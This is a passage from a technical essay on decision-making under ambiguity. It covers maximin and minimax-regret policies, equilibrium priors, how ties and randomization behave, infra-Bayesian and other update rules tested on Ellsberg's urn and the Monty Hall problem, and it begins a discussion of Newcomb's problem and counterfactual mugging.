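The converse does hold if only one policy is Bayes-optimal for the equilibrium prior. Under the conditions of the minimax theorem, a maximin policy exists and is Bayes-optimal for that prior, so it must be that one policy. This applies to the A/B agent that knows $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.9, because only A is Bayes-optimal for its equilibrium prior.

Uniqueness is sufficient but not necessary. If $p$ is between 1/3 and 0.9, the two actions tie at the equilibrium prior of 1/3, but A still guarantees 1/3 while B guarantees only 0.05.

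Whenever the agent has to randomize to get its guarantee, several policies tie for best under $\mu^*$. The value of a mixture under $\mu^*$ is the average of its components' values, and no component can exceed the maximin value under $\mu^*$, so a mixture reaches that value only if each of its components does. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that every prior has a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy, which need not solve the maximin problem. A planning program that breaks ties arbitrarily can therefore return a policy that lacks the guarantee.

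Two randomly generated decision processes that last five rounds illustrate this. Two policies were optimal at the worst-case prior for regret. Each was also optimal on one side of that prior, and its regret depended on which process was real. The minimax policy had the same regret in both processes. In a larger experiment, with five states, two actions and 1,000 rounds, the approximate minimax policy was more robust over six test priors than a policy optimized for the approximate worst-case prior, although nothing guarantees this for approximate solutions.

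Computing the prior more precisely doesn't help. An agent that arrives at $p=0.334$ instead of 1/3 finds that A is the only Bayes-optimal action, so it plays A and its guarantee is 0. The same error in the policy does little harm, since playing A with probability 0.334 still guarantees 0.333.

### Ties and unreached histories

In a problem with several steps, a tie may arise only after a particular observation. Suppose the A/B agent first sees a signal, 1 or 2, that matches the true environment with probability 3/4. The equilibrium prior now gives environment 1 probability 1/7. Signal 1 raises this to 1/3, where A and B tie. Signal 2 lowers it to 1/19, where B is clearly better, so the policies below all play B after signal 2.

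| Probability of A after signal 1 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Under the equilibrium prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3/7 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 3/7 | 0.25 |
| 4/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 3/7 | 0.375 |

After signal 1, the agent has the same payoffs and the same probability for environment 1 as in the original problem, but it now has to play A with probability 4/7 instead of 1/3. The difference comes from what it does after signal 2. In environment 2, that signal appears three quarters of the time and already earns the agent 0.375 on average, so the agent can play A more often after signal 1. The posterior and the remaining payoffs are therefore not enough to determine how a maximin agent should break a tie.

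The converse can also fail because the equilibrium prior gives some history probability zero. Suppose a night watchman gets 0.4 for doing the rounds on a quiet night and 0 for resting. If an alarm sounds, the watchman gets 1 for calling the fire brigade and 0 for ignoring the alarm. When an alarm has probability $r$, the best policy is worth $0.4+0.6r$, so Murphy sets $r=0$. Under this prior, "do the rounds, but ignore any alarm" is Bayes-optimal because an alarm has probability zero. However, the worst-case value of this policy is 0, while doing the rounds and calling the brigade if an alarm sounds guarantees 0.4.

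Even the maximin rule constrains the watchman little here. Calling the brigade with probability 0.4 is enough for the same guarantee of 0.4, although always calling is better if the alarm sounds. Kosoy noted this kind of problem in *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents*, the essay where she proposed minimizing regret. A Nash equilibrium puts too few constraints on what an agent does in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. She suggested requiring a stricter kind of equilibrium, such as a quasi-perfect or proper one, and left the details for later. In these equilibria, each player's choices must remain optimal when opponents occasionally make mistakes. For the watchman, any positive probability of an alarm makes calling the brigade the only optimal response. In the A/B example, by contrast, a small change in the prior makes one pure action uniquely optimal,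 but neither pure action guarantees anything.

### Agents that cannot randomize

Now suppose the agent can't randomize, and add an action C that pays 0.3 in both environments.

| Action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case | Better than C when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | $p>0.3$ |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $p<0.4$ |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

C is the maximin choice, but it is not Bayes-optimal for any prior in the set, because under every prior either A or B earns at least 1/3 in expectation. A deterministic maximin choice can therefore fail to be E-admissible. The proof that maximin policies are Bayes-optimal does not apply here because it requires the maximin and minimax values to be equal. The agent can guarantee only 0.3 with a deterministic choice, while the best action earns at least 1/3 in expectation whichever prior Murphy chooses.

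If the agent can randomize, playing A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise beats C in both environments. This mixture has a value of 1/3. C would be Bayes-optimal for some prior exactly when its payoff was at least that high, and the two values would then be equal even without randomization. If C's payoff were only 0.01, a deterministic maximin agent would still choose it and give up nearly all of the 1/3 that a private lottery could guarantee.

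The maximin choice can be admissible even when the values are unequal. A farmer who must choose a single crop chooses millet, which guarantees 1, although Murphy can't hold a well-informed farmer below 2. Millet is still Bayes-optimal for a farmer who is sure of a dry season. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that their game generally has no value when the agent can use only deterministic policies, but they leave the question open. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues derive separate treatment rules for decision makers who can randomize and for those who can't.

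Repetition can sometimes replace a lottery. Suppose the agent acts three times in the same environment and sees no payoffs until the end. Playing A once and B twice earns an average of 1/3 in either environment, more than playing C three times. But if the set allows the environment to change from round to round, then in the worst case the agent meets environment 2 when it plays A and environment 1 both times it plays B. It then earns nothing, so playing C every time is again the maximin policy.

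C does satisfy the weaker condition of maximality, since neither A nor B is better than C for every $p$. If mixtures are available, C fails this condition too, because some mixture of A and B is better than C for every $p$. This is an example of a general result that Troffaes mentions, that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when the set of options is convex. Levi objects to assuming that the set is always convex. If every mixture of the available options were also available, nobody could face a choice between just two options, and the theory that infers preferences from such choices would lose its basis.

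Levi also objects that the maximin rule of Gärdenfors and Sahlin ranks a suitable mixture of his two gambles above refusing both, yet requires refusal when only the gambles and refusal are available. This is consistent, because the rule selects the mixture once it is available. The objection does show that a maximin agent has a reason to look for a private source of randomness. Whether it can find one depends on its surroundings, and a predictor may make this impossible.

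### The same prior with a different policy

The agent with only A and B plays A twice as often when it minimizes worst-case regret as when it maximizes worst-case utility, even though the equilibrium prior is $p=1/3$ in both cases. Ties explain this difference too. Regret is again the shortfall from the best action in the true environment.

| Probability of A | Utility in environment 1 | Utility in environment 2 | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 |
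|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (maximin) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 (minimax regret) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the prior, both policies have expected utility 1/3 and expected regret 1/3, so the prior alone doesn't determine which one the agent should follow. For any fixed prior, expected regret is a constant minus expected utility, so the same policies are Bayes-optimal under both rules. The rules differ in which of these policies leaves Murphy no reason to change the prior.

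The two priors can differ. If the agent also has an action that pays 0.4 in both environments, a utility-minimizing Murphy can choose any $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4. A regret-maximizing Murphy must choose $p=0.4$, because the constant, $0.5+0.5p$, rises with $p$. A regret-minimizing agent then plays A and the safe action with equal probability, and its expected regret is 0.3 in either environment.

Kosoy's original proposal had the same structure. In *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, an imaginary opponent, Metanoia, picks a member of the incomplete model to maximize the agent's regret. The agent's regret under a lottery over environments can differ from its regret in their average. Suppose Metanoia picks environment 1 with probability 1/3 and environment 2 otherwise. An agent that always plays A earns 0.5 less than it could have whenever environment 2 is picked, so its expected regret is 1/3.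 If Metanoia instead picks the averaged environment with $p=1/3$, A is a best action there and the agent has no regret. Metanoia's equilibrium strategy is therefore generally a lottery over members of the set, even though the set is convex.

Kosoy also asked whether regret might justify Nash equilibrium better than the usual account, which only requires each strategy to be a best response to the others. She noted that a player can often switch to another best response and destroy the equilibrium. In the A/B example, an agent that switches to always playing A loses nothing as long as the prior stays at 1/3, but Murphy can then do better by moving to environment 2.

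Others have combined equilibrium with regret in different ways. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) describes an earlier proposal by Hyafil and Boutilier, in which players take one another's strategies as given, as in a Nash equilibrium, but measure regret over one another's types, the private characteristics that affect payoffs. Without private characteristics, their solution reduces to Nash equilibrium. In *Iterated Regret Minimization* itself, players also minimize regret over what the others might do.

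*Statistical Games* (Konczer, 2024) studies games in which an adversary chooses a scenario and the other player collects data, then guesses the scenario or bets on it. Work from 2025 applies a related idea to games of incomplete information, where players don't know everything that affects the payoffs. It adds a fictional player whose payoff is regret, and proves that an equilibrium exists using John Nash's 1951 fixed-point construction. The result can be read as an ordinary equilibrium among Bayesian players, except that the game determines their priors instead of taking them as inputs. These priors need not be consistent with one another. As in the A/B example, a player's prior alone would not determine its strategy if several strategies tie.

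### Priors that change with the options

A Bayesian uses the same prior whatever the options are, but an equilibrium prior depends on the options as well as on the payoffs. In Ellsberg's urn, let $\beta$ again be the probability of black, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If the agent can bet on red or on black, Murphy minimizes $\max(1/3,\beta)$, so every $\beta\le1/3$ is an equilibrium prior. If the agent can bet on red-or-yellow or on black-or-yellow, Murphy minimizes $\max(1-\beta,2/3)$, so every $\beta\ge1/3$ is an equilibrium prior.

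The only prior in both ranges is $\beta=1/3$, which leaves the agent indifferent within each pair, so no single equilibrium prior explains both strict preferences.

Suppose the agent instead treats the two choices as one problem, choosing a bet from each pair and adding up the payoffs.

| First bet | Second bet | Expected total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Black or yellow | 1 | 1 |
| Black | Red or yellow | 1 | 1 |
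| Red | Red or yellow | $4/3-\beta$ | 2/3 |
| Black | Black or yellow | $2/3+\beta$ | 2/3 |

The only equilibrium prior is now $\beta=1/3$, but the strict preference for the usual choices disappears. Betting on black and on red-or-yellow covers every colour exactly once, so it guarantees 1, just as the usual pair of bets does. Under the prior, all four combinations are worth 1, including the two that guarantee only 2/3. An agent that acted on the prior alone could therefore choose either of those two.

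Option C shows the same dependence for an agent that can't randomize. The agent chooses C when its only other option is A or its only other option is B, but C is Bayes-optimal in the first case if $p\le0.3$ and in the second if $p\ge0.4$. Levi uses a similar pattern to distinguish his own view from strict Bayesianism, which requires an agent to maximize expected utility under the same probabilities in every choice. His quasi-Bayesian may use different members of the set in different choices, but some member must justify each choice, so Levi would reject C when A, B and C are all available.

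### Belief or by-product

An equilibrium prior may be something the agent believes or only a by-product of solving its decision problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe two ways to understand a prior over decision processes. Either the agent selects the prior to express its belief about which process is likely, or nature draws the process from a distribution that the agent may not know. Murphy's prior fits neither description exactly, because Murphy is imaginary and the agent need not think its surroundings resemble Murphy's choice.

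The equilibrium prior can arguably be called a belief. An agent with no reason to prefer one prior to another still needs a way to choose, and this worst-case prior is a definite answer that it can calculate. The 2025 work on games accordingly interprets its equilibrium as a rule for selecting priors, and calls the results subjective. In a single decision, an observer can't distinguish a maximin agent that can randomize from a Bayesian who holds the equilibrium prior and breaks ties in the right way.

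A maximin agent and a Bayesian who acts on the equilibrium prior can respond differently to a side bet. Suppose someone offers the A/B agent a ticket that costs 0.20 and pays 1 in environment 1. A Bayesian who believes that $p=1/3$ values the ticket at 0.33 and always buys it. The maximin agent recomputes its policy for the whole problem, and now always plays B and buys the ticket with probability 1/2. This earns $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ in environment 1 and $0.5-0.5\times0.2=0.4$ in environment 2. The new equilibrium prior is $p=0.2$, equal to the ticket's price. The offer contains no information about the environment, so it would be strange if the offer changed a belief about which environment is real.

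On the by-product reading, the prior measures how much each environment matters to the guarantee. If all payoffs in environment 1 of the original problem rise by 0.03, the maximin value rises by 0.01 after the agent adjusts its policy. The same increase in environment 2 raises the value by 0.02. These gains are 1/3 and 2/3 of the increase, which are the probabilities the equilibrium prior gives to the two environments. Economists call such a number a shadow price. This reading also explains why an equilibrium prior can give probability zero to something the agent considers possible. A small increase in what the watchman can earn after an alarm doesn't raise his guarantee, because a quiet night is his worst case.

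Even where Levi allows the worst case as a tie-breaker, he denies that an agent who uses it has adopted a pessimistic prior. In his view, to suppose so is to think like a strict Bayesian. Konczer makes the more radical proposal of basing the concepts of probability and statistics on games instead of on chance devices or degrees of belief. A number such as $p=1/3$ could then count as a probability even if it were nobody's degree of belief.

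The belief reading is most plausible for an agent that makes one plan covering every option it will ever have. Nobody can then surprise it with a new ticket, and a single prior can serve for the whole plan. But the prior still doesn't break ties, and it may assign probability zero to possible events. The watchman's incomplete model contains the environment in which the alarm sounds, but his equilibrium prior assigns the alarm probability zero. If he kept only that prior and then heard the alarm, Bayes' theorem would give him no posterior.

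## Updating a set of environments on evidence

If the watchman keeps his whole incomplete model instead of a single prior, he needs a rule for updating the set when an alarm sounds. The obvious rule is to drop every member that gave the evidence probability zero, condition the rest by Bayes' theorem, and apply maximin again. This is ordinary Bayesian updating when the set has one member, but with a larger set it can overturn a plan that the agent made in advance.

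### How conditioning reverses a plan

In the second pair of bets on Ellsberg's urn, the agent chooses black-or-yellow, which wins with probability 2/3, over red-or-yellow, whose worst case is 1/3. Suppose someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The first bet now wins only on black and the other only on red. In the environment where black has probability $\beta$, Bayes' theorem gives

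$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+\beta},\qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{\beta}{1/3+\beta}.$$

The lowest value for red is 1/3, at $\beta=2/3$, and the lowest value for black is 0, at $\beta=0$. The agent therefore wants to switch to red.

If the ball is yellow, both bets pay 1. So the agent prefers black-or-yellow now, although it knows it will be indifferent after "yellow" and will prefer the other bet after "not yellow". This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that a plan judged best in advance still be judged best after each observation. After "not yellow", the agent would pay any fee below 1/3 to swap bets. If the fee is 0.10, then judged before the announcement, holding black-or-yellow and paying to swap after "not yellow" guarantees only 0.23, whereas never swapping guarantees 2/3.

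The reversal doesn't depend on extreme compositions of the urn. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) uses an urn in which black, the uncertain colour that stays possible after the announcement, has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. In advance, the worst case is 2/3 for the bet that includes black and 1/2 for the bet that includes red. After the announcement, the worst cases are 1/3 for black and 0.4 for red, so the agent again switches.

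This happens because Murphy changes environments between the two comparisons. Once yellow is ruled out, the worst urn for the black bet is the one without black balls. That urn was harmless in advance, because two thirds of its balls are yellow and the bet wins on those. The announcement "not yellow" also had a probability of only 1/3 under that urn, but was certain under an urn without yellow balls. Conditioning each member of the set separately discards this difference.

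### Dilation

Some observations make an agent's probabilities less precise, whatever the result. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) illustrates this with an example from Walley. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss taken alone is fair, but the second may depend on the first in any way. Let $d$ be the probability of heads on the second toss if the first lands heads. Since the second toss is fair overall, its probability of heads after tails must be $1-d$.

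Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second toss is exactly 1/2. After the first toss, it can be anything from 0 to 1, whether that toss landed heads or tails. Statisticians call it dilation when the interval of probabilities for an event widens after every possible observation.

Grünwald and Halpern consider dilation quite reasonable in itself, since the agent really doesn't know how the tosses are related. It causes trouble when combined with maximin. Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. An agent that hasn't seen the first toss buys the ticket and expects to gain 0.10. An agent that has seen it refuses, because the worst case is now a loss of 0.40. Before the first toss, the agent would thus pay up to 0.10 to avoid seeing a result that costs nothing to look at. (The urn reverses a plan without dilation, because the news that the ball is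 yellow would settle every question about its colour.)

Grünwald and Halpern trace such reversals to a confusion between two games. In the first, Murphy picks an environment before the observation and has to keep it, while in the second, Murphy picks after seeing the observation. The best plan made in advance is an equilibrium strategy for the agent in the first game. Conditioning every environment in the set and applying maximin again is an equilibrium strategy in the second. Each strategy is consistent within its own game. Information can hurt the agent in the second game because Murphy sees it too. The first game better describes an urn filled before the draw, since its contents can't change after the announcement.

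### Scaled measures with offsets

In the infra-Bayesian update, Murphy still plays the early game, choosing the environment before the evidence arrives. Each element of the set is now a pair $(m,b)$, where $m=\lambda\mu$ is a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories scaled by $\lambda\ge0$, and the number $b$ is an offset. If $u_\pi$ is the utility from following policy $\pi$, the pair gives $\pi$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[u_\pi]+b$. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest. In an ordinary incomplete model, every pair has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$.

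When the agent observes an event $L$, it changes each pair as follows:

$$(m,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\Big(m|_L,\;\; b+\sum_{h\notin L}m(h)\,g(h)\Big).$$

The measure $m|_L$ keeps only the histories compatible with $L$, and the agent doesn't rescale it to a total of 1. The function $g$ gives the utility of the other histories under the agent's plan, so the offset stores the utility the agent expected on branches it has now ruled out.

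In the urn, after the evidence "not yellow", the measure in the pair for a given $\beta$ still assigns 1/3 to red and $\beta$ to black. The offset is $2/3-\beta$, the probability of yellow, because both bets would have paid 1 on yellow.

| Bet | From the measure | Offset | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $\beta$ | $2/3-\beta$ | $2/3$ | 2/3 |
| Red | $1/3$ | $2/3-\beta$ | $1-\beta$ | 1/3 |

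In every problem of this kind, the agent keeps to its plan because the worst cases are the same as before the observation. Splitting a policy's expected utility into a part from $L$ and a part from the other histories doesn't change the sum, so it doesn't change the minimum over the set. Policies that agree on the ruled-out histories therefore keep their ranking, and a maximin policy stays optimal after every observation.

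With the scale but not the offset, black would be worth $\beta$, with a worst case of 0, and red would be worth 1/3, so the agent would switch as before. Murphy would favour environments that made the evidence unlikely, because little of their measure survives the update.

The last step rescales the values so that a payoff of 0 on every remaining history is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. In Ellsberg's urn this changes nothing, because these two values are already 0 and 1. In Epstein and Schneider's version a sure payoff of 0 is worth 1/6 before rescaling, so rescaling lowers the value of black from 2/3 to 0.6 and the value of red from 1/2 to 0.4. Rescaling changes the values of all policies in the same way, so it can't alter a choice. If the set has a single member, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' theorem.

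*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a program that carries out this update while storing only the set's corner points, because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners. Kosoy has credited Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule from 1993, which they stated using rankings of acts, without measures or offsets.

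Offsets also prevent the reversal in the coin example if the agent starts from a good plan. Suppose it plans to buy the 0.40 ticket after either result of the first toss, and the first toss lands heads. Buying contributes $d/2-0.20$, and the offset from the tails branch is $(1-d)/2-0.20$. These add up to 0.10 for every $d$. If the agent refuses, only the offset remains, and its worst case is −0.20, so buying is better. If the agent had instead planned to refuse after tails, the offset would be 0. Buying after heads would then have a worst case of −0.20, so refusing would be better. The update therefore preserves whatever plan the agent used to calculate the offsets, even a poor one.

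The agent also needs its utility function to update its beliefs. A Bayesian can pass a posterior on to someone with different goals, but an infra-Bayesian's offsets are useful only to an agent with the same utilities and the same plan for the other branches.

### Filling in the other branches from one environment

Kosoy's earlier rule, for fuzzy beliefs, replaces the offsets with a single environment that describes all the branches not taken. Let $\varphi$ be the agent's fuzzy belief, which gives each environment a degree of membership. The agent first finds the equilibrium environment

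$$\mu^*=\arg\min_\mu\max_\pi\big[V(\pi,\mu)-\varphi(\mu)\big].$$

Suppose the agent has observed the history $h$, and let $\nu$ be a possible description of everything that follows. Write $[\nu]$ for the environment that behaves like $\nu$ after $h$ and like $\mu^*$ everywhere else. The updated degree of $\nu$ is

$$(\varphi\mid h)(\nu)=\varphi([\nu])+\text{constant},$$

where the constant brings the highest degree back to 1.

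For the second pair of bets on the urn, every probability of black from 1/3 upwards is an equilibrium prior. Let $b$ now stand for the one the agent uses as $\mu^*$. After "not yellow", a continuation is just a probability $r$ that the ball is red. Since $\mu^*$ gives "not yellow" the probability $1/3+b$, the combined environment gives red the probability $(1/3+b)r$. The agent knows that red has probability 1/3, so only one continuation has degree 1:

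$$r^*=\frac{1/3}{1/3+b}.$$

This is what Bayes' theorem yields for $\mu^*$. Other continuations have lower degrees, and we have to check that Murphy doesn't prefer them. The smallest concave function that equals 1 on the original model assigns a colour distribution with probability $\rho$ of red the degree $\min(3\rho, 1.5(1-\rho))$. Against the black bet, Murphy would want to raise $r$ above $r^*$. Each unit of increase lowers the bet's value by 1 and the degree by $0.5+1.5b$, so the penalty is at least as large as the gain whenever $b\ge1/3$. Lowering $r$ against the red bet carries a larger penalty, $1+3b$ per unit. The values of the bets are therefore those under $r^*$.

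| Black's probability $b$ in $\mu^*$ | Black after "not yellow" | Red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The agent keeps to the plan for every $b$ above 1/3. At $b=1/3$ the bets are equally good, so the agent may switch to red and end up with a policy that guaranteed only 1/3 in advance. The definition of $\mu^*$ allows $b=1/3$.

An agent could simplify further by conditioning only $\mu^*$ and discarding the rest of its belief. If the maximin plan was Bayes-optimal for $\mu^*$ in advance, it remains so after any observation with positive probability under $\mu^*$. The plan's expected utility under $\mu^*$ is an average over observations, so if another continuation did better after one of them, switching to it would raise the average, and the original plan would not have been optimal. However, the same reasoning applies to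 every policy that is Bayes-optimal for $\mu^*$, including those without the maximin plan's guarantee.

For the A/B agent with the 3/4-reliable signal, always playing B is such a policy. Kosoy's fuzzy rule doesn't exclude playing B after signal 1 either. Environment 1 is the bad case for B, but the rule fixes the signal-2 branch to match $\mu^*$. Murphy could move only the signal-1 branch towards environment 1, and the penalty for the mismatch between branches exceeds the gain. With offsets, Murphy can still choose environment 1 as a whole, so the agent sees that always playing B is a mistake.

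After an observation to which $\mu^*$ assigns probability 0, such as the watchman's alarm, the fuzzy rule gives every continuation degree 1, because $[\nu]$ never reaches $h$ and so behaves exactly like $\mu^*$. The agent then loses whatever it knew about what follows an alarm.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider still condition every member of the set, but they apply this rule only to rectangular sets. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the next observation from one member and the conditional distribution after each observation from any member, possibly a different one for each observation. Murphy therefore gains nothing by picking again after an observation, so the early and late games have the same value.

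Their theorem assumes the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms at every point in time, some technical conditions, and an axiom that only the remaining possibilities matter for later choices. Under these assumptions, an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it maximizes the worst case over a closed, convex and rectangular set and conditions each member on what it learns. Grünwald and Halpern prove a related result for one observation. If the set is rectangular, any policy that is maximin after conditioning is also maximin in advance. The converse requires every member to give every possible observation positive probability. The watchman's set violates this condition, and calling the brigade with probability 0.4 is maximin for him in advance but not after the alarm.

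The urn's set isn't rectangular for the announcement about yellow. Let $n$ be the probability of "not yellow" and $r$ the probability of red given "not yellow". Each can range from 1/3 to 1, but in the original set their product is always 1/3. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original lets them vary separately:

| Bet | Probability of winning | Worst case in the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
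| Black or yellow | $1-nr$ | 0, at $n=r=1$ |
| Red or yellow | $1-n(1-r)$ | 1/3, at $n=1$, $r=1/3$ |

The agent is now consistent, because it prefers red-or-yellow both before and after the announcement. But it has given up the preference that Ellsberg's example illustrates, and its set includes an urn with only red balls, although it knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Schneider find the same in their version, where the enlarged set gives worst cases of 4/9 and 1/2. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

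They defend rectangular sets for problems where the agent's knowledge concerns one step at a time. Their example is a random walk that moves up at each step with a probability between $(1-\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\kappa)/2$, whatever happened before, where $\kappa$ measures the ambiguity. The earlier model in which odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9 and even bits are unconstrained is rectangular for the same reason. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. The original urn set is rectangular if the agent will be told whether the ball is red, because the probability of red is fixed and black can have any share of the remaining probability.

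For other problems, Epstein and Schneider separate the laws an agent thinks possible from the set it uses to evaluate plans, which may be larger. On this view, the agent needn't think the all-red urn is possible. The enlarged set still gives valid guarantees, but they can be much too low. Using this set, the agent values a bet on black-or-yellow at 0, although it knows the bet wins with probability 2/3.

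### Ignoring evidence, or revising the prior

For some sets of environments, the best plan ignores the observation. Suppose an agent must predict a bit that is 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing another bit that may be related to it in any way. Grünwald and Halpern show that the best plan is to predict 1 regardless, which fails a third of the time. An agent that conditions every environment in the set on the observation considers all probabilities possible whichever bit it sees, so it guesses at random and expects to fail half the time.

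Ignoring an observation is optimal if, for every probability distribution of the outcome that the set allows, the set contains a member with that distribution in which the observation and the outcome are independent. For a closed convex set, this follows from equilibrium priors. Murphy has an equilibrium distribution of the outcome against an agent that can't see the observation. By the condition, the set contains a member with this distribution in which the observation is independent of the outcome. Against this member, no policy has a higher expected value than the agent can guarantee without the observation. Walley's coin meets the condition because independent tosses are among the possibilities.

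Ignoring the evidence is not a general solution, however. Grünwald and Halpern consider the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens one of the others, revealing a goat. Nobody knows how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats. Suppose switching has a tiny cost. The best plan is always to switch, which wins with probability 2/3. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened keeps door 1 to avoid the cost, and wins with probability 1/3. A contestant who conditions every member of the set on the opened door thinks the chance that the car is behind door 1 may be anything from 0 to 1/2, switches about half the time, and wins about half the time.

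Another family of rules uses the evidence to choose among the members. Giacomini and colleagues report that statisticians have no agreed way to update a set of priors. The options range from conditioning every member to conditioning only those that gave the data the highest probability, which is called maximum likelihood updating. These two rules coincide when all members give the data the same probability, but even then they may not preserve the agent's earlier plan. In Walley's example, every member gives heads on the first toss probability 1/2, so both rules keep the whole set and the agent still refuses the ticket.

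*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) applies the idea to an agent that acts on one "benchmark" prior but recognizes a set of other plausible ones. When new evidence arrives, the agent finds the plausible priors that made it most likely. Among these, it picks the one whose posterior is closest in relative entropy to the benchmark's posterior, makes it the new benchmark, and applies Bayes' theorem. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 20 blue and at least 10 green, and the benchmark assumes 40 blue. If the agent learns that a drawn ball is not green, conditioning the original benchmark would give blue a probability of 4/7. The agent instead moves to a prior with 50 blue balls, the most the urn can hold, and arrives at 5/8.

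In Ellsberg's urn, maximum likelihood updating after "not yellow" selects the urn without yellow balls, so black is worth 2/3 and red 1/3. The offsets gave the same values because yellow would have paid 1, the highest possible payoff. In Ellsberg's first pair, yellow pays nothing, and a maximin agent chooses red over black. After "not yellow", it would keep red if it used offsets but switch to black if it used maximum likelihood updating.

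### Should ruled-out branches affect a choice?

With offsets, an agent's choice between the same two bets after the same announcement depends on the payoff $g$ it would have received on yellow. The bet on black is worth $\beta+(2/3-\beta)g$, and the bet on red is worth $1/3+(2/3-\beta)g$.

| Payoff on yellow | Worst case of black | Worst case of red | Choice after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
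| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | red |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | tie |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | black |

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) motivates its study of update rules with the same contrast, using an urn of 120 balls and two pairs of bets that differ only in whether the excluded colour pays 0 or 1. Many economists object to preferences that depend on this difference, because once the ball is known not to be yellow, a payment for yellow can't benefit anyone. The principle that preferences should ignore such payments is called consequentialism. Epstein and Schneider make it an axiom, which excludes agents that care about parts of the event tree they know can no longer be reached.

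The closed branches provide evidence, since an urn with few black balls made "not yellow" less likely. This is a good reason to remember how likely each environment made the observation, but it doesn't explain the table, because those likelihoods are the same whether yellow pays 0 or 1.

A better reply is that a maximin agent wants a guarantee for its policy as a whole. The black-or-yellow bet guarantees 2/3 because any shortage of black balls comes with a surplus of yellow ones. The payments on black and yellow hedge each other, so an agent that drops black once yellow is excluded loses that guarantee. Over many draws from the same urn, keeping the bet wins two thirds of the time on average. Switching after each "not yellow" wins with probability $1-\beta$, which falls to 1/3 if the urn contains no yellow balls. An agent that conditions every member would also pay to avoid free information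 or to restrict its own later choices, and those payments are hard to defend on consequentialist grounds.

The reply is less convincing for someone who faces a single draw. They can agree that the plan was best and still object that the black bet might now have no chance of winning, while the red one wins with probability at least 1/3. The offset is then a payment they might have received but didn't. The answer that they should carry out the plan anyway assumes that one should choose policies rather than separate acts. Kosoy's theory is built on this view, so the dependence on closed branches is expected within the theory, but the theory can't serve as an independent argument for it. The reply also works only if the agent had a plan, because someone who first hears of the urn after the announcement has no earlier guarantee to protect.

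Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, state that an ambiguity-averse agent generally has to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. In their variation of Ellsberg's experiment, people chose before and after a signal, and most of the ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles. Suleymanov cites the same research as finding that about one in five of the neutral subjects violated dynamic consistency. He takes this as evidence that ambiguity affects how people update even when it doesn't affect their initial choices.

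Hill (2020) rejects the dilemma, arguing that economists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better formalization removes its conflict with non-expected-utility theories. Grünwald and Halpern's two games partly support this view, since each rule is consistent when the agent plays the same game throughout. The urn remains a hard case because its contents don't change after the announcement, yet the comparison that favors red assumes Murphy can choose them again.

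## Problems in which someone predicts the agent

In some problems, unlike Ellsberg's urn problem, the environment depends on the agent's plan because someone predicts the plan and acts on the prediction. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that these problems are a special case of a world too complex for the agent's hypotheses, because an agent can't fully predict its own predictor.

### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

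*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) credits Newcomb's problem to Nozick (1969). Omega, a predictor that is always right, offers the agent a closed box and an open box containing \$1,000. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Omega put \$1 million in the closed box beforehand if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Agents who take only the closed box leave with \$1 million, and agents who take both leave with \$1,000. Yet the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so taking both seems to add \$1,000 whether or not that box is empty.

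Vladimir Nesov posed the other problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for \$100. On heads, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $0.5\cdot10{,}000-0.5\cdot100=4{,}950$ dollars, and refusing is worth nothing. But once Omega asks for the money, the agent knows it has missed the \$10,000 and will gain nothing by paying.

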